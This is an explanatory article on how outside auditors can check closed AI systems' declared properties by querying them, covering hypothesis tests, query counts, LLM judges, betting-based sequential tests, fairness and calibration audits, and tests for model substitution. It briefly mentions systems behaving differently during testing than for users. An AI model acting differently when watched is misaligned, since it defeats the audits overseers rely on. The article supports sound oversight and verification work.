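# Auditing closed AI systems for declared properties without the weights, and scoring the auditors

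## What does it mean to audit a closed AI system for a declared property?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against criteria set beforehand. The criteria can come from a law, an industry standard, or a company's claims about its own product. A declared property is a specific, checkable claim of this sort, such as a failure rate below a stated limit.

An AI system is closed when its maker does not publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it and examine its internals. Users of a closed system send requests to the company's servers and get replies, and outside auditors often have much the same access.

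The provider is the company that runs the closed system and makes the declaration. The auditor is the independent person, team or program that judges whether the declaration is true. Writers have not settled on names for the different kinds of auditor. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call an auditor internal if it belongs to the organisation under audit, external if it works for that organisation under contract, and third-party if it has no such tie, as with a regulator or journalist. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "third party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit. By that convention, the journalists and academics who have exposed many faults in AI systems are not auditors. Who hires and pays the auditor affects whether the verdict is credible, but what the evidence can establish depends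 more on how much of the system the auditor can see.

### What the provider withholds and what the auditor sees

Providers keep weights and training data to themselves partly because these are trade secrets, which the law often protects. Cen and Alur cite California's consumer privacy act, which requires risk assessments from some businesses but does not make them disclose trade secrets. Security is another reason. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that deeper access could expose model weights and other sensitive assets to leaks, theft or sabotage, and that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. Privacy is a third reason, since training data can contain personal information.

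Withholding the weights reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used ordinary access through an API (the interface that outside software sends requests to) to reverse-engineer characteristics of a model and extract training data. People have also used it to distil models, by training an imitation on the original's replies.

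So access is a matter of degree. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort it into three levels, and each step up shows the auditor more and costs the provider more secrecy:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the provider risks giving away |
|---|---|---|
| Query access (black-box) | Replies to inputs of the auditor's choice, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Some characteristics of the model, pieces of training data, material for an imitation |
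| Partial access (grey-box) | Some internal information as well: the probabilities of possible next words, or activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to a reply); sometimes permission to train the model further on the auditor's own data | Details of the architecture, such as the width of the model's layers |
| Full access (white-box) | All activations, plus gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output | Internal parameters, possibly the weights themselves |

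Not everyone uses "grey-box" this way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the records around a deployed model (logs, system prompts, traces of the tools it called) but none of its internals. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "grey-box audit" alone what the auditor saw.

Cen and Alur compare query access to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights could also inspect every component. They argue that auditors should have at least query access, because the other things a provider might share don't determine how the finished system behaves. Models with the same training data or the same architecture can differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness, whereas queries test the finished model itself. Cen and Alur concede that queries reveal nothing about the developers' intentions or working practices. But a failure rate describes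 outputs, so querying is the natural way to measure it. Researchers dispute how much an auditor gains by also examining the model's internals.

### The parts of a declaration

Nobody can test the statement "the model is safe". Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, made this complaint about the ethics principles that AI companies were then adopting: outsiders could not tell whether a developer's actions matched them. They called instead for verifiable claims, by which they meant falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. For a claim about how a system behaves, that takes four parts:

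1. the quantity, meaning what the auditor counts or measures, with a rule for deciding each case;
2. the population of inputs that the claim covers;
3. the limit that the quantity must not cross;
4. the version of the system, and the date.

Suppose a provider advertises its assistant as safe. "Safe" could mean that it refuses to help with crimes, gives sound medical advice or keeps one user's data from another, so a critic and a defender of the product could both be right. To turn this claim into a declaration, the provider and the auditor write down which replies count as failures and who judges the doubtful ones, and they agree on a pool of requests. The provider then declares that a named version of the assistant, on a named date, fails on at most 1% of requests from the pool. To check this, the auditor sends 200 random requests from the pool and counts the failures.

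The declaration covers much less than the word implies. It applies only to requests in the pool, and would be nearly worthless if most of those were easy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that even robust verification of a technical rule doesn't establish whether the rule serves the purpose people had in mind. An auditor cannot settle that question by sending more requests.

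Two other papers divide a claim in much the same way. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires a robustness claim to identify the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. Its example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when random noise of a stated severity degrades the test images. Evidence from that test would not apply to blur or fog. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) expresses the same idea in symbols. A generator G produces inputs x, a fixed model M returns M(x), and a rule φ assigns 1 or 0 to each pair of input and output. If φ is 1 for a failure, the average of φ(x, M(x)) over the inputs that G produces is the failure rate, p. In the running example, G is a random draw from the pool, and the declaration is p ≤ 0.01.

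The word "fixed" in that formula is the fourth part of the declaration and the one most at risk in practice, because providers change their models, the software around them and the filters on their outputs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every certification to name the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway it depends on, and to lapse or go to review when any of these changes materially.

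A case from Texas shows what happens when a company publishes a number without the rest. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries for hospitals, advertised its products as "highly accurate". Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported two of the advertised figures, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up.) The Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the metrics likely inaccurate. The findings remained allegations. The 2024 settlement involved no payment, according to the law firm Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement*, and Legal Newsline reported that the company disputed the attorney general's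 press release.

The advertised figures set a limit, so they look far more precise than "highly accurate". But 0.001% and 1 per 100,000 are the same number, so the two claims differ only in what "critical" and "severe" mean. The unit matters as much as the definitions. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, the claim could be true with about 54 severe errors among them; if it is per sentence, it could be true with several times as many. An auditor would need the definitions, the unit, the kinds of patient record covered and the software version before any test could count for or against the claim.

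### Checking a declaration, and looking for what nobody declared

Much of the testing that AI companies and outside researchers do doesn't check a declared property. A red team, for instance, attacks a system in whatever way seems promising and reports the faults it finds. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which covers any activity that measures or characterises a system. Their frontier AI audits include both.

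This difference determines which evidence is relevant. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that in open-ended search, one failure proves that a system is not robust everywhere, but passing a set of targeted tests does not certify that it is. It also notes that a tester who looks for hard cases can draw no conclusion about average performance. A red team that collects thirty embarrassing replies from the assistant therefore has not refuted the declaration. A 1% limit permits failures, and replies found by skilled people searching for them do not show how often a random request from the pool goes wrong. A random sample gives a fair estimate of that rate, but it will probably miss a fault triggered by only one peculiar phrasing in a million.

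A declaration can also be accurate but incomplete. Baker and colleagues, who study how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, separate two tasks: verifying that declared uses of computing power are as claimed and comply with the rules, and verifying that there are no undeclared uses. The same distinction applies to a single provider. The claim about the assistant can be true while the provider runs a second version with weaker safeguards for some customers, or knows of a fault that the declaration doesn't cover. An auditor who can only query the declared system can test whether the declaration is accurate, but not whether it is complete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose other ways to detect omissions, including accounting for the computing power a company uses, randomly sampling its logs and giving whistleblowers protected channels.

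### The audit as a hypothesis test

Two hundred requests are only a sample, so the audit can reach the wrong conclusion. It may by chance fail a compliant assistant, meaning one for which the declaration is true, or pass a violator, meaning one for which it is false. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which makes these risks explicit.

They write the requirement as a function g of the system f, and they call the system compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. For the assistant, g(f) = p − 0.01. The auditor then has to choose between two hypotheses:

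- H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 (the failure rate is at most 1%)
- H₁: g(f) > 0 (the failure rate is above 1%)

H₀ is the null hypothesis, the position the auditor holds until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Cen and Alur read it as a legal presumption. Here the presumption is compliance, so whoever wants to show a violation bears the burden of proof.

The test's evidence is the 200 requests, the replies and the judgement on each. The decision rule turns the evidence into a verdict, for example "flag the system if the failures exceed a certain number". The statistical model is the set of assumptions that connects the evidence with the system: the requests are random draws from the pool, the judging is sound, and the assistant answers the auditor as it answers everyone else. The results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice only if the provider does not treat auditors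 specially. Cen and Alur describe black-box audits as having this guarantee, which is oddly confident because their own closing section lists manipulation by the provider as an open problem.

An audit also needs a tolerance for error. An auditor can go wrong by flagging a compliant system or by passing a violator. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant systems that the auditor flags, and the detection rate is the share of violators that the auditor flags. Cen and Alur use the statistical names, false positive rate and true positive rate, and define each as a probability over the randomness in the evidence and the decision rule. Neither rate means much alone, since an auditor who flags every system has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Lowering the number of failures that triggers a flag raises both rates. Auditors therefore usually cap the false-alarm rate at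 a chosen value, called the significance level, and look for the rule with the highest detection rate under that cap.

Both rates also depend on how far the system's failure rate is from the declared limit. If the limit is 1%, an assistant that fails on 20% of requests is easy to catch. An assistant that fails on 1.1% also violates the limit, but its replies look almost exactly like those of an assistant that fails on 1%. The number of requests needed to tell them apart can be calculated. Testing more declarations also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests twenty true declarations, with the chance of a false alarm capped at 5% for each, should expect up to one false alarm on average.

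A statistical test can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it, so a requirement for a significant result is unclear unless it specifies the null. Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't state which hypothesis is the null. If the null is that the tool complies, and it does comply, more data will not produce the significant result that the rules call for.

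### Reversing the presumption

The auditor can also swap the hypotheses, so that the null is p > 0.01 and the provider has to overturn it. If the auditor has sent no requests, the declaration stands under a presumption of compliance and fails under a presumption of non-compliance, because there is no evidence to overturn either one. With enough failures the declaration fails under both tests, and with a long enough run of good replies it stands under both. Between these extremes, some results fit a compliant assistant and a violator about equally well, and the presumption alone decides the verdict. This range of results is wider when the auditor sends fewer requests.

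Reversing the null hypothesis also changes which error the significance level limits. If the null is compliance, the level caps the chance of flagging a compliant provider. If the null is non-compliance, it caps the chance of passing a violator, so a textbook "false positive" is a non-compliant system that passes the audit. Detection rate and false-alarm rate keep their meaning under either null because they refer to what the auditor flags.

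The burden of proof also affects the provider's incentives. A provider presumed compliant has no reason to help the auditor gather evidence. Cen and Alur observe that if compliance is the null hypothesis under Local Law 144, employers benefit from releasing as little historical data as they can. If the provider must instead prove compliance, withholding evidence means failing the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues take a milder rule from accounting, where auditors draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal of access.

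Cen and Alur presume compliance in their own exposition but leave the choice of presumption to the context. If the provider had to prove compliance instead, an honest small company with a compliant assistant would fail for lack of evidence if it couldn't afford a long audit. That may be acceptable for a system that could do grave harm but excessive for one that recommends films. The parties should agree on the presumption before the auditor sends the first request, because afterwards each side will know which one favors it.

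## How many queries does it take to confirm or refute a declaration?

Suppose the auditor flags the assistant if it fails on 5 or more of the 200 requests. An assistant that fails on exactly 1% of the pool, the most that the declaration allows, will produce 2 failures on average, but some draws will contain more by bad luck. If the requests are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures is

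P(k) = C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick k requests out of 200. Adding the terms from k = 5 upwards gives the chance of a flag. The table also shows what happens if the auditor moves the threshold by one failure in either direction.

| True failure rate | Flag at 4 or more | Flag at 5 or more | Flag at 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
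| 1% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| 1.1% | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| 2% | 57% | 37% | 21% |
| 3% | 85% | 72% | 56% |
| 5% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

With the 5-failure rule, the false-alarm rate is at most about 5.2%, the rate for an assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time, because every other compliant assistant fails less often. The detection rate is 72% for a violator that fails 3% of the time but only 7% for one that fails 1.1% of the time, and the auditor doesn't know in advance how large a violation to expect. An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes.

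Only more requests improve both rates at once. A standard approximation gives the number needed for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, where p₀ is the limit and p₁ is the violator's failure rate:

n ≈ [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

For a limit of 1%, this comes to about 240 requests to catch a system whose true rate is 3%, about 800 if the rate is 2%, and about 63,000 if it is 1.1%. No practical audit will distinguish 1.1% from 1%, so the parties should also agree on how large an excess the audit has to catch.

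### Clean runs and the rule of three

All of this presumes that the provider complies. If the provider must instead prove its claim, 200 requests are too few to clear any assistant. An assistant that fails on exactly 1% of requests has a 13% chance of getting through 200 without failing, so even a perfect run falls short of the usual 5% standard. A declaration that stands with 0 to 4 failures when compliance is presumed would therefore be unproven if the provider had to prove it.

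To find how long a clean run has to be, set the chance of it equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a system fails on 1% of requests, an auditor needs 299 independent requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Conversely, if n requests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is routine in medicine, where drug trials often record no case of a feared side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance calls for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* limits the rule to samples above 30 and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for the effect, because zero recorded events can also mean poor detection.

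The number of requests needed grows quickly as the limit falls. Confirming a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean requests, and one failure among them raises the requirement to about 4,700. Pieces Technologies advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean summaries to confirm if the rate is per summary. The rule also applies to parts of the pool. If 40 of the auditor's requests concern medicine and none fails, the medical failure rate could still be as high as 7.5%. That figure is an upper bound, and reading it as an estimate makes rare faults seem more common than they are.

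An audit that requires zero failures will often reject an honest provider. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 requests without a failure only 22% of the time. In a longer audit of 2,000 requests that allows up to 12 failures, the same assistant passes about 79% of the time, while one with a true failure rate of 1% still passes less than 5% of the time.

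### When 200 requests are worth fewer

These figures assume that the auditor draws each request separately from the pool. Suppose the auditor instead picks 20 requests and has a language model write 10 paraphrases of each. If one paraphrase of a request fails, the others probably fail too, so each adds less information than a separately drawn request would. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 200/5.5 ≈ 36 independent ones.

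At ρ = 1 the audit effectively contains only 20 requests. One bad request produces 10 failures, which is enough to trigger a flag, so an assistant at the 1% limit is flagged 18% of the time. The detection rate at 3% drops from 72% to 46%. Paraphrases help show whether a fault depends on wording, but the auditor should count each family of paraphrases as one request.

The calculation also assumes that somebody can tell a failure from a success. Human graders are expensive, so auditors increasingly use another language model as the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for its mistakes. Let TPR be the share of bad replies that the judge marks as bad, and FPR the share of good replies that it wrongly marks as bad. If the true failure rate is R, the judge will report

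FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

on average. The auditor should therefore compare the judge's count with the limit converted in the same way, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, where α is the declared limit.

A judge that catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones will report 2.9% failures on average for an assistant at the 1% limit, and more than two thirds of those will be good replies. If the auditor keeps the 5-failure rule, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 69%. To bring it back under 5%, the auditor must raise the threshold to 11 failures, and will then catch an assistant with a true failure rate of 3% only 33% of the time. Catching that assistant 80% of the time takes about 660 requests with this judge and about 240 with a perfect one.

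The auditor must also estimate TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's grades with human grades on a smaller set of replies. Feng and colleagues assume a system is non-compliant and certify it only if the judge's reported rate is below the converted limit by a margin. They widen the margin when the human-graded set is small, to keep the chance of certifying a non-compliant system below the chosen level.

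At a 1% limit, this margin requires many human grades. With the 2% FPR above, their formula implies that the auditor needs about 670 human-graded good replies to give even an assistant that never fails a 50% chance of passing, however many replies the judge grades. Without a judge, 299 human-graded replies with no failures would be enough to confirm that the failure rate is below the limit. Feng and colleagues' main illustration uses a 25% limit, with 100 human grades and 10,000 from the judge. They show that using the judge is better than using human grades alone only if the judge is accurate enough, which for rare failures means that it almost never marks a good reply as a failure.

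### Stopping early

An auditor who checks the result after every reply and stops as soon as it looks significant can exceed the 5% cap on false alarms, which applies to one look at a sample size fixed beforehand. Each additional look adds another chance of a false alarm. One failure in the first five requests would count as significant, since a system with a 1% failure rate fails that early only 4.9% of the time. Two failures in the first 35 would also count, as would three in the first 82. Over 200 requests, an auditor who checks after every reply will flag a system with a 1% failure rate about 14% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* notes that a false alarm becomes certain if the requests continue indefinitely.

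Tests based on betting avoid this. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each request, bets that the assistant fails more often than declared. To bet on a failure rate of 3% against the declared 1%, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.01 = 3 after each failure and by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98 after each success. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 1, so the expected stake stays the same. If the true rate is lower, the auditor loses on average.

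By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake in a fair game ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game runs. Here α is the significance level, so an auditor who wants to cap the chance of a false flag at 5% flags the assistant when the stake reaches 20. The running stake is called an e-process, and tests of this kind are "anytime-valid" because the auditor can check the stake after every reply and stop whenever the evidence is sufficient.

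With these bets, three failures in the first 17 requests end the audit. If the audit reaches request 200, it takes 7 failures to reach a stake of 20, whereas the fixed test needed only 5. More failures are needed because the auditor is allowed to stop early.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether an auditor can detect that a service sends some of its traffic to a different model from the one it advertises. In 2,000 simulated runs per case, a betting test, which can stop as soon as it has enough evidence, stopped after about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of model from the same family, and after about 68 when it was a distinct model. Detection was above 99% in both cases. These averages were comparable to the fixed number of queries that the auditor would otherwise have set. When the only difference was the temperature, a setting that controls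 how random a model's replies are, the test detected it within 200 queries in fewer than 1% of runs, because the two systems behaved almost alike.

### Choosing the requests as results arrive

Betting alone doesn't let the auditor choose requests freely. The game above is fair because each random request from the pool has at most a 1% chance of failure if the declaration is true. Suppose the assistant fails a medical question and the auditor sends twenty more. The assistant may fail 10% of medical questions and still meet its limit over the whole pool, so the auditor would win the bets against a compliant system.

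*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* deals with this by changing the hypothesis to a pair of "dueling" null hypotheses. The model's null is that there is no failure mode, meaning that every subgroup of inputs above a minimum share of the population reaches a threshold score. The auditor's null is that, within a budget of m observations, the auditor's search strategy will settle on subgroups that score below the threshold.

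The auditor keeps a stake against each null. At each step, it picks a suspect subgroup, draws a random case from it and updates its stake against the model's null. If that null is true, every subgroup is good enough, so these bets lose or break even on average whichever subgroups the auditor picks. The more powerful versions of the test also use earlier replies to set the suspected failure rate, and spread the stake over different starting points in case the auditor needs time to find the fault.

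If the stake against the model reaches 1/α first, the system fails the audit. If the stake against the auditor's null reaches it first, the system passes. If neither does, the audit is inconclusive. The second stake starts to change only at observation m, because the paper proves that no valid test can provide useful evidence about the auditor's null before then, while the search might still succeed on its last try.

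A failed audit means that some sizeable subgroup falls below the threshold, but a declaration about the average can still be true. If a subgroup makes up 5% of the pool, its failure rate must exceed 20% to push the overall failure rate above 1% on its own.

A pass certifies much less. It only rejects the claim that every subgroup the auditor picked from observation m onwards was failing, and an auditor who never picks a failing subgroup will easily reject that claim. The paper proves that a pass amounts to robustness if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that it eventually settles on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. But the theorem holds only as the budget grows without limit, and "robust" still covers only subgroups above the minimum share.

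The experiments show that the length and outcome of an audit depend heavily on the auditor. In one, auditors used hard science questions to test a simulated system that the researchers had made worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew where the fault was needed only 15 to 25 observations to fail the system, but auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed it. The paper calls those passes mathematically correct, since the system had passed those particular audits, but warns that people might mistake them for evidence of robustness.

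The second experiment audited a real language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories, yet it learned to sample most from those with the lowest agreement.

When an auditor reports many separate faults, some will be flukes. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses the same betting evidence to limit the expected share of false findings among the behaviours that an adaptive search reports.

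### Fewer queries for fairness gaps

Some declarations are about differences between groups, such as a claim that a hate-speech filter works about equally well on comments about different religions. Auditors can test these declarations with fewer queries by choosing the queries well, and two 2026 papers propose methods for choosing them.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap as a difference in AUC, the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. After a first batch of queries, the auditor trains two small models to imitate the system. Both must roughly reproduce the scores seen so far, but one makes the gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. These two gaps are the ends of the range of values still compatible with the evidence. The auditor then queries the cases on which the two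 models disagree most, retrains both models, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

They compared this with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random within each group:

| System audited | Error allowed in the gap | Active selection | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier, deliberately biased | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| Hate-speech classifier, deliberately biased | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
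| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The headline result, the 41-fold saving in the first row, comes from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. On the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold at the tight tolerance and small at the loose one, and active selection did worse than stratified sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. The stratified figures also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% interval of 1,268 to 7,652 around the figure of 5,956.

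Hartmann and colleagues counted queries until the average error fell below the tolerance, which required knowing the true gap. An auditor who doesn't know the gap would have to stop when the interval looks narrow. The interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time on the hate-speech classifier, but less often on GPT-4.1-mini. When the imitations differ in architecture from the audited model, they advise treating the interval as a proxy for uncertainty, not as a guarantee. The method also assumes that the auditor already has the correct label and group for every case, so it reduces queries to the provider but not labelling work.

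*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) defines the gap as the largest difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. In each query, the auditor submits a set of people, one from each group, and learns only how their decisions differ. It keeps all the comparison patterns that fit the answers so far, draws sets at random, and queries only those on which the remaining patterns disagree. This reveals less of the model than asking for individual decisions, which matters to a provider worried about its model being imitated.

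The experiments used small models on standard datasets about criminal reoffending, credit and students. They compared errors at a fixed number of queries, so they don't show how many times fewer queries the proposed method needs to reach a given error. After 1,000 queries, the method usually had a smaller error than the alternatives, except for an auditor that tried to reconstruct the whole model. That auditor sometimes reached almost zero error because its finite list of candidates included the true model.

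Both methods save queries because replies to some inputs help predict replies to others. The 1% of inputs on which a provider's system fails may follow no pattern that an imitation could learn, in which case choosing queries cleverly gains little over drawing them at random.

Hartmann and colleagues also object to pass/fail verdicts based on small query budgets. They prefer to report an interval and declare non-compliance only if the whole interval lies beyond the legal standard. For the assistant, 4 failures in 200 give a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. This result passes under the 5-failure rule, but the interval is so wide that the auditor has learned little about the true failure rate.

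### Calibration and the "verification tax"

A provider might also declare that its assistant is well calibrated, meaning that when it reports 90% confidence it is right 90% of the time. Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that such claims are much harder to check than failure rates. The paper is an April preprint by a single independent author, and its main theorems are about calibration rather than all the properties an auditor might test.

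The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Wang's central result is that the best achievable error in estimating it from random samples shrinks in proportion to

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

where ε is the model's error rate, m is the number of samples with known correct answers, and L limits how abruptly miscalibration can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many samples. For a plain failure rate it takes four times as many. Wang calls the rate a law that no estimator can beat, but the proved lower bound is weaker than the upper bound by a logarithmic factor, and the preprint lists closing that gap as an open problem.

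With L = 1, ε = 1% and 200 samples, the formula gives 0.037, ignoring constants, so the auditor could not tell a calibration error of 1 percentage point from one of 3. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions, Wang puts the floor at about 0.028 for a model with a 16% error rate, though the formula gives 0.025 with the stated inputs. The floor for accuracy is 0.006. Differences between models that are smaller than the floor should count as ties.

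The formula gives a smaller absolute uncertainty as the error rate ε falls. Wang's summary, "better models are harder to audit", therefore holds only if the auditor wants precision in proportion to the error rate, so that a model with a tenth of the errors has to be checked ten times as finely. That is reasonable for a system whose few errors are serious. Estimating calibration to that precision takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², or about 10,000 at an error rate of 1%.

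Merely detecting miscalibration as large as the error rate takes fewer samples. Wang places a threshold near m × ε = 1, where m is the number of samples and ε is the error rate, below which no method can detect it. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold is about 100 samples. The reasoning resembles the rule of three, since a sample that probably contains no errors gives an auditor nothing to compare with the stated confidence. Detection improves sharply around this threshold in Wang's simulations, but the theorem proves only that detection is impossible below about m × ε = 1/32 and possible above some constant that the preprint leaves unspecified.

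Wang also finds that choosing queries reduces the auditor's error. If the auditor can select inputs by the model's stated confidence, the error is proportional to √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. For 200 samples at a 1% error rate, the auditor's error falls from 0.037 to 0.007.

The most sweeping result concerns evaluation without labels (known correct answers). A model could receive the same inputs, give the same replies and report the same confidence in two worlds where the correct answers differ, so that it is well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other. An evaluator who sees no correct answers must return the same verdict in both, and so will be badly wrong in at least one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case error is at least 1/2 (for L of 1 or more), however many queries the evaluator makes. Wang applies this to models that assess themselves and to models that judge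 other models.

The argument is sound as a worst case, but it assumes the evaluator knows nothing about the subject. A judge that can do arithmetic can work out the correct answers to an arithmetic test itself. The result also does not apply to failures that are recognisable from the reply alone, such as a reply that prints a credit card number. It does show that a judge's verdicts carry no guarantee until someone checks a sample of them against the truth, as Feng and colleagues do.

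Wang's experimental support for this result is weaker than the proof. Confidence had no significant correlation with the size of the calibration gap in 80% of model and benchmark pairs according to the preprint's abstract, but in 89% according to a later section. Some of these tests had almost no chance of finding a significant correlation. In one, the correlation was −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give.

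## How can an auditor know that the tested system is the one users get?

An audit's verdict applies to the system that answered the auditor's requests. Users may get something else if the service runs a different model for them, the provider has updated the model since the audit, or the system behaves differently during testing.

The tested system can differ from the one users get even when the provider acts in good faith. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded its Claude models' replies for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor whose 200 requests all reached servers without the bugs would have measured a different failure rate from the one many users experienced.

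An audit can still be accurate when a service secretly uses a second model. Suppose the service sends a random tenth of all requests, including the auditor's, to a cheaper model that fails 10% of the time, while the main model fails 0.5% of the time. The mixture fails on 1.45% of requests, and a long enough audit will detect that rate. The verdict goes wrong when the auditor and the users get different mixtures, for example because they buy access from different resellers or send requests at different hours.

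### Comparing two sets of replies

Asking a model what it is may not reveal which version is running. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked open models to identify themselves and learned, at best, the model family and its developer. The models answered questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Those details matter because a provider can save money by running a smaller model from the same family, or by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision.

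Statistical tests compare the replies themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, described a test that later papers use as their benchmark. The auditor needs a reference, meaning a copy of the model that the auditor trusts, and then proceeds in four steps:

1. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the reference and to the live service, several times each.
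2. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). This count is the pair's similarity.
3. Add the average similarity within the reference set to the average within the live set, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets. The result is the distance.
4. Pool the replies, deal them at random into two new sets, and compute the distance again. Do this about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one.

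If both sets come from the same model, a reference reply resembles a live reply as much as it resembles another reference reply, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose two reference replies match at 6 positions on average, two live replies at 6.4, and a reference reply and a live reply at 5.2. The distance is 6 + 6.4 − 2 × 5.2 = 2. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 2 or more, the p-value is 1.2%, and an auditor working at the 5% level concludes that the two sources differ.

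In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts made from Wikipedia passages and an average of ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text). The test always detected when the model had been replaced with a different one, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about 75% of the time.

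They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model offered by one service) that sold access to Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven returned text that differed statistically from the output of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. The test can't distinguish a cheaper model from a badly implemented setting, so these results don't show that the eleven endpoints were cheating customers. A different distribution also isn't necessarily worse. On a coding task, the distance between two services' output distributions correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.392).

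### Honest services also differ

Cai and colleagues later applied the same test to quantized versions of smaller models, and it detected them less than 20% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier median of 77.4%. They also trained text classifiers to recognise quantized models, but these did no better than chance.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request). The null hypothesis therefore has to include every honest configuration, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any of them will also miss some substituted models.

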